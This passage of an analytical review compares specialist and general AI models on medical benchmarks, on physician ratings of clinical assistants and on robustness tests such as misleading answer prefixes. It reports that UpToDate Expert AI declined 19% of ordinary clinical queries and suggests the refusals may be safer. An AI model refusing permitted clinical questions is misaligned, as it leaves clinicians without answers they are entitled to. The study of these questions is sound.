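| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.4% | 41.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | 51.5% | 28.5% |
| MedReason-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% | 35.1% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 57.8% | 37.3% |
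| BioMed-R1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 61.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | – | 66.0% | 43.6% |

Every medical model in the table scored higher on the existing tests than the general model it was built from. On hospital records, however, MedGemma scored ten points lower than Gemma, and the two Qwen-based medical models stayed within about a point of Qwen2.5-7B. The Llama-based medical models all improved, but Llama was the weakest starting model. Some of their gain may come from learning to handle questions with several correct options, which Llama may have handled poorly.

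Qwen3-8B, which had no medical fine-tuning, had the highest average of any small model on both MR-Bench and the existing tests. On MR-Bench, it led the best specialist, MedS³-8B, by 0.3 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its lead was larger on the existing tests, where even the smaller Qwen3-4B-Thinking outscored BioMed-R1-8B, 62.5% to 61.3%.

MR-Bench treats what the hospital did as the correct answer. Another drug might have been just as suitable, and the doctors may sometimes have chosen badly, so a score of 44% does not mean the other 56% of answers were dangerous. But this problem affects both a medical model and the general model it was fine-tuned from, so it probably does not explain why MedGemma scored lower.

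### Specialists against the strongest general models

On MR-Bench, the large general models scored far higher than every small specialist model. GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 64.1%, Gemini 3 Pro 61.3% and DeepSeek-V3.2 58.9%. This comparison is relevant to a hospital choosing a product, but the specialists were so much smaller that a developer can't use it to judge whether medical training works.

In *When Cases Get Rare*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) included larger medically fine-tuned models in their tests. They built 639 questions from case reports about patients whose treatment went beyond standard guidelines. GPT-5.2 turned each report into a question about the next step, and Claude Opus 4 changed details such as the patient's age. The team kept only questions that physicians judged to be realistic and to have correct reference answers. The models answered in their own words, with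 and without case reports in the prompt.

| Model | No report | One retrieved report | The original report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 56.0% | 76.8% | 89.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 51.2% | 71.0% | 84.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) | 44.9% | 69.2% | 82.5% |
| Llama-3-Med42-70B (2024) | 42.1% | 63.4% | 78.1% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B (2024) | 37.6% | 63.1% | 76.1% |
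| MedGemma 27B (2025) | 37.1% | 63.4% | 78.7% |

Without documents, all six general models in the study beat all three specialist models. The ranking may overstate GPT-5.2's performance, because it helped write the questions and also marked the answers, although physicians agreed with 93 of the 100 marks they checked. The marking was also strict. For a man bleeding into his chest from a damaged artery, one model recommended urgent angiography (imaging of the blood vessels) with embolisation to block the bleeding. It lost the mark because the expected answer was angiography alone.

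Access to the right document mattered more than the choice of model. With one retrieved report, MedGemma scored higher than GPT-5.2 did without any. But the library contained the original report for every question, so a doctor with a new case should expect less help from retrieval. The two older specialist models could also fit little retrieved text in their input. When Lee and colleagues supplied three reports instead of one, OpenBioLLM fell from 63.1% to 47.6% and Med42 from 63.4% to 59.2%, while GPT-5.2 rose to 81.1%.

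In their July 2026 survey, *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities*, Peng, Li and colleagues tested 18 models and found that specialist models led at predicting diagnoses, while general models led at decision support and dialogue. The best specialist model, QoQ-Med, scored 60.5% on diagnosis prediction, compared with 27.2% for the best general model. On decision support, the general model o1 scored 74.4%, compared with 63.6% for the best specialist model. Peng and colleagues suggest sending diagnostic questions to specialist models and the rest to general models.

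The evidence doesn't fully support that advice. The largest medical model had 14 billion parameters and the largest general model had a trillion, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of medical training. The medical models' lead in diagnosis also comes mostly from QoQ-Med and ClinicalGPT-R1. QoQ-Med scored only 8.8% at judging how urgent a case was, which would be surprising if it were broadly good at diagnosis. Ren and colleagues found that ClinicalGPT-R1 scored much lower on the existing tests than the model it was fine-tuned from, apparently because of faults in its published weights. Peng and colleagues took their questions from existing datasets, so the two models may have trained on similar material.

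### Why the studies disagree

The age of the starting model explains much of the disagreement. On the eight existing tests, the most successful medical training raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 9.8 points. Replacing Llama with Qwen3-8B, a newer general model of the same size, raised the score by 14.5 points without medical fine-tuning.

Size matters partly because larger models have already learned more medicine, but a large model can still have gaps. Med42 improved on Llama 2 even at 70 billion parameters, whereas OpenBioLLM barely improved on the newer Llama 3 at the same size. Medical training seems to help most when the starting model is weak, but KMed-31B's improvement on Qwen3.8-27B suggests that a recent model can still benefit.

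The training material also has to resemble the task. Most open medical models are fine-tuned on English examination questions, and they improve most on questions of that kind. Ren and colleagues included JMED, a test in Chinese, on which HuatuoGPT-o1-8B scored 35.2% and Llama without medical fine-tuning scored 42.5%. m1 also scored eight points lower on JMED than the model it was fine-tuned from.

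Test questions in the training data can inflate the scores of both medical and general models. MedReason scored 15.6% on MedXpertQA when Thapa and colleagues retrained it without that test's questions, while Ren and colleagues got 21.8% with the published model. Different testing methods probably do not explain the gap, because the two groups' scores for HuatuoGPT-o1-8B were within a point of each other, although Thapa and colleagues tested a version without reinforcement learning. About six points of the published MedReason model's score may therefore come from training on the questions. General models may have the same advantage on Lee and colleagues' test, since the case reports are freely available online and could be in the newer models' pretraining data.

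### Training on a hospital's own notes

The best argument for specialist training is that general models have rarely seen some kinds of medical text. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) points out that clinical notes are full of abbreviations and fragments, unlike the grammatical prose in journals and on websites. Earlier models trained on such notes handled clinical text better than general ones. But this training is expensive, and the model may retain private information about patients.

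Lavender Jiang and colleagues at NYU Langone Health tried the approach on a large scale in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (2025). They trained the Lang1 family of models from scratch on 80 billion tokens of the hospital's notes mixed with 627 billion tokens of internet text. They tested the models on five tasks, including predicting whether a patient would return within 30 days, how long the patient would stay and whether an insurer would refuse to pay.

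Before fine-tuning on the five tasks, both general and specialist models did poorly on four of them. After fine-tuning, the Lang1 model with one billion parameters beat fine-tuned general models up to 70 times its size by roughly four to seven points of AUROC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who had the outcome than to one who did not. This comparison is fairer than most because the general models were fine-tuned too.

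This result does not apply to every kind of medical training. In Peng and colleagues' survey, the medically fine-tuned models did even worse than the general models at predicting length of stay. The best of them scored 10.4%, compared with 41.1% for DeepSeek-V3, but none had trained on records from the hospital in question. A hospital that wants such predictions may have good reason to train a small model on its own notes, though that model would serve a different purpose from one that answers doctors' questions.

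## General models compared with commercial clinical assistants

A doctor with a clinical question is more likely to open a commercial product than a fine-tuned research model. OpenEvidence estimates that 40% of physicians use its clinical AI assistant (Spichak, 2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*). Two studies from June 2026 had conflicting results on whether such assistants are better than general models. General models did better in *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath et al., 2026, *Nature Medicine*). OpenEvidence did better in a preprint later that month, but it had supplied most of the questions and paid the doctors who judged the answers.

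### Three tests of general models and assistants

Vishwanath and colleagues compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI on 500 MedQA examination questions and 500 HealthBench conversations. They work at NYU Langone Health, the hospital group that also trained Lang1.

A third test used 100 anonymised queries that clinicians had typed into the hospital's private version of GPT during routine work. Twelve doctors, three per answer, rated the answers from 1 to 4 on clinical correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. This test also included Google AI Overview, the summary that appears above Google's search results.

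The MedQA and HealthBench scores below come from TechTarget and eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. The doctors' ratings come from the journal's *Peer Review File*, which contains the reviewers' reports and the team's replies. The 95% intervals for MedQA are calculated from the scores and the number of questions.

| System | MedQA | HealthBench | Doctors' mean rating |
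|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% (95.6–98.5) | 79.3% | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% (91.8–95.9) | 88.0% | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% (87.3–92.5) | 77.0% | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% (86.6–92.0) | 62.6% | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% (85.3–90.9) | 61.3% | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |

On MedQA, Gemini and GPT-5.2 were clearly ahead of both assistants, but Claude beat OpenEvidence by only three questions out of 500. These results soon went out of date. In September, Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that a newer OpenEvidence model, Darwin, had scored 100%.

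The gap on HealthBench is at least 14 points, too large to be due to chance with 500 conversations. But the scores look generous, since GPT-5.2's 88.0% is about 30 points higher than OpenAI's own result for the much newer GPT-6 Astra on the full test. Vishwanath and colleagues included only single-message conversations and used a different set of markers, so their scores are useful for comparing systems within the study but not with results from elsewhere.

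The two public tests, MedQA and HealthBench, also appear to have compared new general models with assistants from several months earlier. Between the first and second versions of the article, the team replaced GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with newer models. It ran the general models in February 2026 but apparently kept the assistants' answers from September to November 2025. The team collected new answers from the assistants for the doctors' test, which makes that test the fairer comparison.

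### What the doctors' ratings show

In the doctors' test, every statistically significant difference was between a general model and one of the other three products. The differences were modest, and OpenEvidence's mean was about 0.3 points below the average of the general models on a scale from 1 to 4.

The doctors often disagreed about individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.10 to 0.20. Most disagreements were between neighbouring scores, such as 3 and 4. When the team merged the scores into acceptable (3 or 4) and unacceptable (1 or 2), the adjusted agreement rose to between 0.55 and 0.83, equivalent to agreement on roughly 78–92% of answers.

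A single answer's score is therefore unreliable, but each system's mean comes from 300 ratings, so much of the noise cancels out. All 12 doctors ranked the general models above the two clinical assistants. However, averaging cannot remove a preference that the doctors share. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the study, told Spichak that such ratings favour general models because those models are more fluent and conversational.

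The results for the four criteria support that view. The systems differed most on clarity and least on clinical correctness. OpenEvidence had the lowest mean score for clarity, 2.84, although its correctness was comparable with the others'. Vishwanath and colleagues concluded that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge.

That is probably too simple. If the overall rating is a plain average of the four criteria, OpenEvidence averaged about 3.37 on the three besides clarity, and raising its clarity score to that level would close only about two-fifths of the gap. The doctors' written comments also point to problems beyond style. At a reviewer's request, the team sorted 101 comments on low-scoring answers by type of error. A comment could count under several types, and the table shows the four most relevant.

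| System | Factual error | Incomplete | Safety-critical omission | Disorganised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| OpenEvidence | 4 | 15 | 12 | 13 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 2 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Google AI Overview | 7 | 15 | 8 | 0 |

OpenEvidence made about as many factual errors as GPT-5.2 and Claude but left out safety-critical information three times as often. These counts are only a rough guide because they come from optional comments and the team chose the categories afterwards.

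The general models' lead was largest on clarity and smallest on correctness, which suggests that they mainly presented their answers better. The results are not good evidence that general models reason better about medicine, because the doctors judged only finished answers and nobody sorted the queries by whether they required inference or a single fact.

UpToDate Expert AI's low rating may instead reflect how often it refused to answer. It refused 19% of the queries, compared with 1–3% for OpenEvidence and the general models and 6% for Google AI Overview. If its mean includes the refusals, and the doctors gave each one the lowest score, then the answers it did provide averaged about 3.68, roughly the same as Gemini's. After a refusal, the doctor has to look elsewhere, which takes time but may be safer than getting a poor answer.

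The doctors also flagged answers that were harmful or contained invented information, and the systems did not differ significantly on either measure (P = 0.55 for harm and 0.42 for invention). With 100 queries, this is weak evidence that the systems are equally safe, since even a system that gave no harmful answers in 100 could have a true rate of up to about 3%.

### Objections and replies

One peer reviewer called the first version of the study circular because OpenAI had created HealthBench, an OpenAI model (GPT-4.1) was the only grader, and another OpenAI model scored highest. Vishwanath and colleagues replaced the single grader with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. This reduced OpenAI's influence, but these three graders were also the general models being tested. The reviewer said some circularity remained, and the team agreed to treat the doctors' ratings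 as the main evidence and HealthBench as supplementary.

Reviewers also objected that the general models might have seen MedQA and HealthBench in training. Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's co-founder, later made the same complaint and accused the researchers of "naked intellectual dishonesty". The team had added the 100 clinicians' queries in response to the reviewers, because those queries had never been public. The general models also did better on these queries, so contamination is unlikely to explain the whole result, though it could still have inflated their lead on the public tests.

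Access to the systems was also unequal. The team sent questions to the general models through programming interfaces, with web search switched on, but had to type them into the assistants' websites. A website can add hidden instructions or shorten an answer. Vishwanath and colleagues replied that the assistants had no public programming interface. They declined a reviewer's suggestion to match the length and format of the answers, arguing that doctors experience these as part of the product. That is reasonable for a comparison of products, but it makes the study less informative about the models' medical ability.

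The origin of the 100 queries is a more serious problem for the doctors' test, and the reply about contamination does not address it. Clinicians had chosen to ask a GPT system these questions, and they may use other tools for other questions. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case. If many clinicians do the same, queries from a GPT system will suit general models.

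After publication, both companies publicly criticized the study. UpToDate said the sample was limited and impossible to reproduce because the researchers had released the scoring guide and some examples but not all 100 queries. Its owner, Wolters Kluwer, had already argued in May in *Clinical AI evaluation must go beyond benchmark wins* (2026) that evaluators should consider a clinician's intent and the possible risks of an answer. OpenEvidence used social media to accuse the researchers of bias, as AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’* describes, and asked the journal for a retraction and a public apology.

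OpenEvidence also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and that the article appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed relevant interests under the rules of the hospital and the journal. The public dates do not settle the dispute. The team submitted the article on 1 December 2025 and was already testing OpenEvidence that September, so it would matter whether the request and refusal came before then.

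### The study that OpenEvidence supported

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, used 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026. They compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all with web search. Each of 149 doctors saw pairs of unlabelled answers to questions in their own specialty and chose the better answer on five criteria, with ties allowed. The main measure was:

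win difference = (wins − losses) / number of comparisons

For example, doctors judged OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of their comparisons and less accurate in 14.7%, a win difference of 30.3 points. The remaining 40.3% were ties. The table shows each system's average against the other three, with 95% intervals for accuracy.

| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness | Source quality |
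|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 24.7 (18.4 to 30.8) | 29.6 | 38.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 (−9.3 to 6.3) | −13.7 | −14.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 (−9.5 to 5.3) | 3.5 | −2.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 (−29.1 to −13.3) | −19.4 | −22.1 |

OpenEvidence also led on completeness and ease of verification. Its lead in accuracy was 22.6 points among doctors without an OpenEvidence account and 33.8 points among those with one, so familiarity may have helped but cannot explain the whole lead. On 187 questions from HealthBench, its lead in accuracy was smaller, at 14.1 points.

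Length explains part of GPT-5.5's poor result. Its answer was shorter in 83% of comparisons, and when its answer was longer, its win difference for accuracy was slightly positive. OpenEvidence led by 17.2 points even when its answer was shorter.

The scores for source quality are harder to interpret because the table comes from the two-thirds of doctors who saw the answers without citations. Some answers name a guideline in the text, but these doctors could not inspect the list of sources, so their ratings may partly reflect how authoritative the writing sounded. Among the doctors who did see citations, OpenEvidence's win difference for source quality rose to 59.3. Vishwanath and colleagues did not assess citations, which are one of the main reasons to use a clinical assistant.

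OpenEvidence helped design the study's data collection, supplied the questions from its platform, sent out the survey and paid the doctors. None of the authors works for the company. Feng analysed the results without knowing which system was which, following a plan fixed in advance, and the team has released the questions, answers and ratings. These safeguards make a biased analysis unlikely, but they cannot correct for questions that favour one product. The company emailed 12,000 doctors and only 1.2% completed the survey, so the participants may also be unrepresentative.

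Most of the 20 sample questions in the preprint depend heavily on factual knowledge, such as what size separates a lung nodule from a lung mass, or what share of patients in a particular cancer trial had a certain stage of disease. A product that searches medical papers should do well on such questions. The preprint is therefore better evidence of a system's ability to look up facts than of its clinical reasoning.

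Feng and colleagues also had the three general models judge the same pairs of answers. The models generally agreed with the doctors that OpenEvidence was best, but ranked the other systems differently. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. The three models' combined rankings had almost no correlation with the doctors' (−0.067). This casts some doubt on the HealthBench results of Vishwanath and colleagues, who also used a panel of three models. However, their panel followed a marking scheme instead of choosing between two answers.

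Both studies included Gemini 3.1 Pro, which beat OpenEvidence in the first and lost to it in the second, so newer general models cannot fully explain the reversal. OpenEvidence may have improved between February and June. Feng and colleagues suggest several other explanations, including that their study used a larger group of doctors matched by specialty, and direct comparisons instead of separate scores. The source of the questions seems at least as important, because each study took its queries from one of the systems being compared or from a related one.

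### A benchmark that traces the evidence

In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested two medical systems and eight general models on questions that did not come from either medical system's company. Their Med Evidence Bench has 1,536 items, all in Chinese: 319 multiple-choice questions about guidelines, 852 that describe a patient and ask a specific question, and 365 that present a real laboratory report without stating the problem.

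Doctors divided each expected answer into small criteria and gave each one a weight. They linked every medical claim to a passage in a particular version of a guideline, textbook or similar source, and checked that the passage applied to the patient in question. Another language model then marks each criterion as met or not met. The Evidence Trace Score is:

score = points earned on items without a critical safety error / points available on all items

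One item concerns the risk of liver scarring in a patient with fatty liver disease. Suppose, using invented weights, that the doctors gave 2 points for noticing the abnormal results, 3 for calculating a standard risk index, 2 for naming the guideline that sets the threshold, 2 for applying the threshold and 1 for recommending a suitable next step. An answer that does everything except name the guideline earns 8 of the 10 points. If it also treats a missing test as normal, it earns no points.

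The two medical systems had the highest overall scores. Baichuan-M4, successor to Baichuan-M3, scored 0.563, and OpenEvidence scored 0.449. The best general model, Kimi-K3, scored 0.446, almost the same as OpenEvidence. The table gives results for these three systems and two other general models on the open-ended items. Its last column combines both kinds of item and adjusts for answer length.

| System | Question stated | Laboratory report only | Both, adjusted for length |
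|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M4 (June 2026) | 0.658 | 0.374 | 0.531 |
| OpenEvidence (May 2026) | 0.363 | 0.447 | 0.385 |
| Kimi-K3 (July 2026) | 0.442 | 0.345 | 0.411 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 0.374 | 0.313 | 0.371 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (September 2026) | 0.448 | 0.213 | 0.319 |

Baichuan-M4's lead is clear, but OpenEvidence falls behind Kimi-K3 after the adjustment. OpenEvidence ranked first when it had to find the problem in a laboratory report, but seventh when the problem was stated. Zhao and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about medical systems in general from two examples. They used OpenEvidence through its website and did not give the general models retrieval. Most of the guidelines were Chinese, which may have favoured Baichuan-M4, although seven of the eight general models also come from Chinese developers. The study did not include Claude or Gemini.

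All ten systems answered at least 311 of the 319 guideline questions correctly. On the laboratory reports, they averaged 77% of the points for noticing relevant findings, but only 39% for calculations, 37% for applying evidence and 16% for recommending what to do. The two formats differ in many ways, so the large difference in scores may not come only from a gap between knowledge and reasoning. The guideline questions come with answer options and the name of the guideline, while on the reports the model has to decide what to discuss.

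Part of the gap also reflects whether a model cites its sources. The average score for matching findings to evidence was 17%, but those points required naming a source, which the prompt did not ask for. Every system scored higher for applying a rule than for stating and sourcing it, so the models sometimes used the right rule without saying where it came from. Doctors did not take the test, so it is hard to judge how poor these scores are.

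### Whether retrieval could weaken an answer

Vishwanath and colleagues could not determine why the assistants did worse, because the companies that make them do not disclose how they are designed. Oermann has suggested that retrieval may be partly responsible. In a July 2026 news story reproduced in Connecticut Hospital Association's *DAILY NEWS CLIP* (2026), he said that such tools can retrieve the wrong references and questioned whether their medical content improves the answers.

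Retrieval can return a guideline for a different group of patients, which the model may then follow instead of better knowledge from its training. The model may also misread the right paper. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW–Madison School of Pharmacy, 2026) describes a study that found errors in OpenEvidence's answers about medicines, including misread research and a dangerously high dose. If the search finds nothing suitable, a product designed to be cautious may decline to answer, which might explain some of UpToDate's refusals.

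Extra documents can also lower accuracy, as they did for two older medical models in Lee and colleagues' tests. An assistant built on a weaker language model could lose accuracy in the same way.

But the general models in the *Nature Medicine* study could search the web too, so retrieval alone cannot explain their lead. Google AI Overview, which also draws on search results, scored about the same as the clinical assistants. All three products may use smaller language models to save time and money. OpenEvidence, for instance, is free to verified American clinicians and earns money from advertising, which gives it a reason to keep the cost of each answer low.

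OpenEvidence's later results also make it unlikely that retrieval is harmful in general. On Zhao and colleagues' laboratory reports, OpenEvidence received 70% of the points for applying evidence, the highest score of any system and nearly twice the average. To measure retrieval's effect directly, researchers would need the company's cooperation to run one assistant's language model on the same questions with and without its medical library.

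## Whether answers survive altered questions and misleading hints

All the scores so far come from questions in their original form. A model can answer these correctly by working through the case or by recognising a familiar combination of words. The mechanic with small pupils and a wheeze is a standard exam case, so a model trained on hundreds of similar cases can choose atropine without reasoning about how pesticides affect the body.

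Altering a question can help separate reasoning from recall. Suppose the original question describes a mechanic who falls ill beside a tractor and needs atropine. In the altered version, his pupils are wide and his skin is hot and dry. These signs suggest poisoning by something that acts like atropine, so giving him atropine would make him worse. A model that weighs the findings should change its answer, while one that links farm work and poisoning to atropine will not. Other alterations, such as reordering the options or adding a wrong hint, don't change the correct answer and shouldn't affect the model's.

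Experienced doctors recognise most illnesses by matching patterns. This becomes dangerous when a case looks familiar but differs in one important detail.

### A wrong answer at the start of the response

Thapa and colleagues tested whether models could recover from a misleading prefix, a wrong tentative answer placed at the start of the model's own response. A language model chooses each token based on everything before it, so if a researcher writes the first sentence of the response, the model continues as though it had written that sentence itself.

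One of their questions is how removing the gene LIG1 affects the instability of a stretch of DNA in myotonic dystrophy, an inherited muscle disease. The team picked a wrong option, "increased instability", and began the model's response with a sentence suggesting that this might be correct but needed a more careful look. The model wrote the rest, and the team marked its final answer as usual. They used three such sentences, each with a different wrong option, and averaged the results over the same 11 benchmarks.

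A model's relative drop is the share of its normal score that it loses. For MedReason-8B, it is (50.4 − 24.4) / 50.4, or 51.6%.

| Model | Normal | With misleading prefix | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (April 2025) | 74.4% | 74.3% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 71.7% | 68.0% | 5.1% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 68.2% | 63.7% | 6.6% |
| QwQ-32B (2025) | 63.4% | 58.1% | 8.4% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-70B (2024) | 66.3% | 60.2% | 9.2% |
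| MedGemma 27B (2025) | 62.6% | 54.0% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-235B (2025) | 68.2% | 58.7% | 13.9% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B (2024) | 52.9% | 45.2% | 14.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained on m23k | 56.1% | 45.3% | 19.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 44.4% | 29.3% | 34.0% |
| MedReason-8B (2025) | 50.4% | 24.4% | 51.6% |

MedReason's score with the prefix, 24.4%, is not far above what guessing would give. Thapa and colleagues report that it copied the planted answer 86% of the time, compared with 73% for HuatuoGPT-o1-8B and 68% for the Llama model trained on m23k. These must be shares of the wrong answers, since MedReason could not have copied a wrong answer on 86% of all questions while getting 24.4% right. On that reading, it copied the planted answer on about 65% of all questions, and the m23k model did so on about 37%. Some of these matches would have happened by chance, since a model that errs at random on a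 four-option question picks any particular wrong option a third of the time.

Thapa and colleagues conclude that medical models are fragile and that larger general models hold up better, but size seems to matter more than medical training. All the general models in their comparison have at least 32 billion parameters or come from OpenAI, while the medical models that did worst have eight billion. HuatuoGPT-o1-70B, a medical model, held up better than Qwen3-235B, a much larger general model. Llama-3.1-8B, which has no medical fine-tuning, had the second-largest drop in the table, and training it on the medical dataset m23k made it more resistant.

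Llama's drop may be larger than it appears. Its normal score of 44.4% comes from answering immediately, but the prompt printed for the prefix test calls for step-by-step reasoning. The relative drop would be 43% if measured against 51.6%, Llama's normal score with that kind of prompt.

They also report that the prefix did more damage on reasoning-heavy questions. Most models did lose a larger share of their normal score on those questions, but partly because that score was lower to begin with. In percentage points, MedReason lost more on knowledge-heavy questions (26.8) than on reasoning-heavy ones (24.4). GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B lost more on knowledge-heavy questions both in points and as a share of their normal score. MedXpertQA also makes up a large share of the pooled reasoning scores, the same problem that inflated the gap without the prefix, and the paper does not split the prefix results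 by benchmark. The results are weak evidence that the prefix disrupts models' reasoning more than their recall of facts.

HuatuoGPT-o1-8B's score depended heavily on the wording of the prefix. It scored 51.3%, almost its normal score, when the prefix described the wrong answer as an "initial hypothesis", but 38.1% when the prefix began "I think the answer is". Thapa and colleagues suggest that the second wording conveys more uncertainty. Alternatively, models may often use those words to introduce a final answer, and so continue by defending it.

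### Models whose reasoning is hidden

The planted sentence seemed to have no effect on o4-mini, but the test may have been easier for that model. Thapa and colleagues print the full prompt only for Llama, where the planted sentence comes directly after the marker that opens the model's turn. They do not explain how they gave the sentence to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI hides o4-mini's chain of thought, so outsiders probably could not have inserted a sentence at the start of it. They could have added the sentence to the question or presented it as an earlier reply. In either case, o4-mini could start its own reasoning before answering and would only have to reject a suggestion, whereas Llama had to contradict a line of reasoning already under way.

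The comparison is more reliable among open models because researchers control the whole response. DeepSeek-R1's drop of 5.1% suggests that a strong reasoning model can recover from a bad start, though the effect could depend on whether the sentence came before the thinking stage or inside it.

### Training models to recover

Thapa and colleagues then tried to fix the weakness. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on m23k again, but gave each training example a 25% chance of starting with a wrong tentative answer, followed by DeepSeek-R1's reasoning to the correct one. Llama's relative drop shrank from 19.3% to 4.9%, and Qwen2.5-7B's shrank from 20.2% to 5.0%. Neither model lost accuracy on ordinary questions.

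The improvement is large and required few resources, but the test favored the trained models. The team drew the training sentences from a list of 38, some of which attribute the wrong answer to a textbook, a journal or a podcast. All three sentences used in the test are on that list, word for word. The models may therefore have learned to discount hints with these particular openings.

The planted answer was also wrong every time, both in training and in the test, so a model could do well by rejecting it without checking. Doing the same in a clinic would be harmful, because a doctor's first impression is often right. Planting the correct answer on some questions would show whether the models had learned to check the planted answer or only to reject it.

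Reinforcement learning may also help. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B had a relative drop of 14.6%, compared with 37.2% for a version that Thapa and colleagues trained with fine-tuning alone. But the two versions come from different training runs, and other results are less favourable. Reinforcement learning on hard reasoning questions left the m23k model's drop almost unchanged, at 19.8%. A model trained only by reinforcement learning, on m23k and the hard questions, had a drop of 31.4%.

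### Removing the correct answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option, such as "Reassurance", with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked whether the new option was correct for each question, and the team kept the 68 where it was. They then tested six models on both versions of these questions, asking each for a chain of thought.

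DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, and o3-mini (January 2025) from 95.6% to 79.4%. The four models without special reasoning training fell much further. Llama 3.3 70B lost 38 percentage points, dropping from 80.9% to 42.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 points.

With only 68 questions, only the large drops are certain. DeepSeek-R1 answered six fewer questions correctly. By an exact test, that drop is statistically significant if no question changed from wrong to right (P = 0.03), but not if even one did (P = 0.07). The published confidence intervals are also slightly wrong. Every limit is a multiple of 1/74, so the team seems to have calculated them from 74 questions instead of 68.

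A model that truly reasons may well do worse on the altered question than on the original, though Bedi and colleagues argue that it should do equally well on both because the clinical reasoning is the same. The model only has to find the best option on the original question, but on the altered one it has to decide that every remaining option is wrong, even though the question's writers chose those options to be tempting. If an examination asks for the most appropriate next step and the best step is missing, a doctor may reasonably choose the second best.

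People also find such questions harder, though apparently not by much. *Does Using None-of-the-Above (NOTA) Hurt Students’ Confidence?* describes a comparison across 20 college-level tests in which questions with this option were slightly harder than average. No doctors took Bedi and colleagues' altered questions, so nobody knows how many points doctors would have lost, but a slight increase in difficulty could hardly explain the models' loss of 38 points.

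A more specific explanation is that many models rarely choose a "none of the above" option, even when it is correct. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Cystoscopic Image Interpretation and Bladder Lesion Classification* tested four models on images of the inside of the bladder, some of which matched none of the named conditions. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised only 9.5–27.3% of these, depending on the prompt. MedGemma 27B recognised 13.6%, and none after the prompt included examples. OpenAI's o3 recognised 45.5% without examples and 63.6% with them. If the same bias towards named answers affects text questions, it explains part of the loss that Bedi and colleagues found. It would still be a serious weakness in a diagnostic tool, because a real patient's disease may not be among the conditions listed.

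An older paper, *Assessing ChatGPT 4.0's Capabilities in the United Kingdom Medical Licensing Examination (UKMLA)*, removed the answer options. ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 73.1% on 130 single-step questions and from 83.6% to 57.4% on 61 multistep ones. The fall may have been larger on multistep questions because the options had helped the model reason, for instance by letting it work backwards from each one. But with only 61 multistep questions, the difference between the two falls could also be due to chance.

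### Questions that punish habit

In psychology, the Einstellung effect occurs when a familiar method comes to mind so readily that it blocks a better one. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces M-ARC, a test of 100 questions written to provoke this effect. The questions combine familiar cues that point to a standard answer with a detail that rules it out.

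One question describes a lethargic patient who takes a blood thinner and has no brain. The options include a brain bleed, which is impossible in this patient, but GPT-4o suspected one because of an abnormal EEG. Another question involves an unreliable blood pressure reading from an amputated limb. OpenAI's o1 recommended measuring again on the forehead with a special cuff, which does not exist. Other questions give a laboratory value just beyond the usual limit for treatment and a reason why that limit does not apply to the patient. In 53 of the questions, the model can choose to seek more information.

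Five physicians averaged 66%. The best models, which date from 2024 and January 2025, were DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and o1 at 48%. Most other models scored below 50%.

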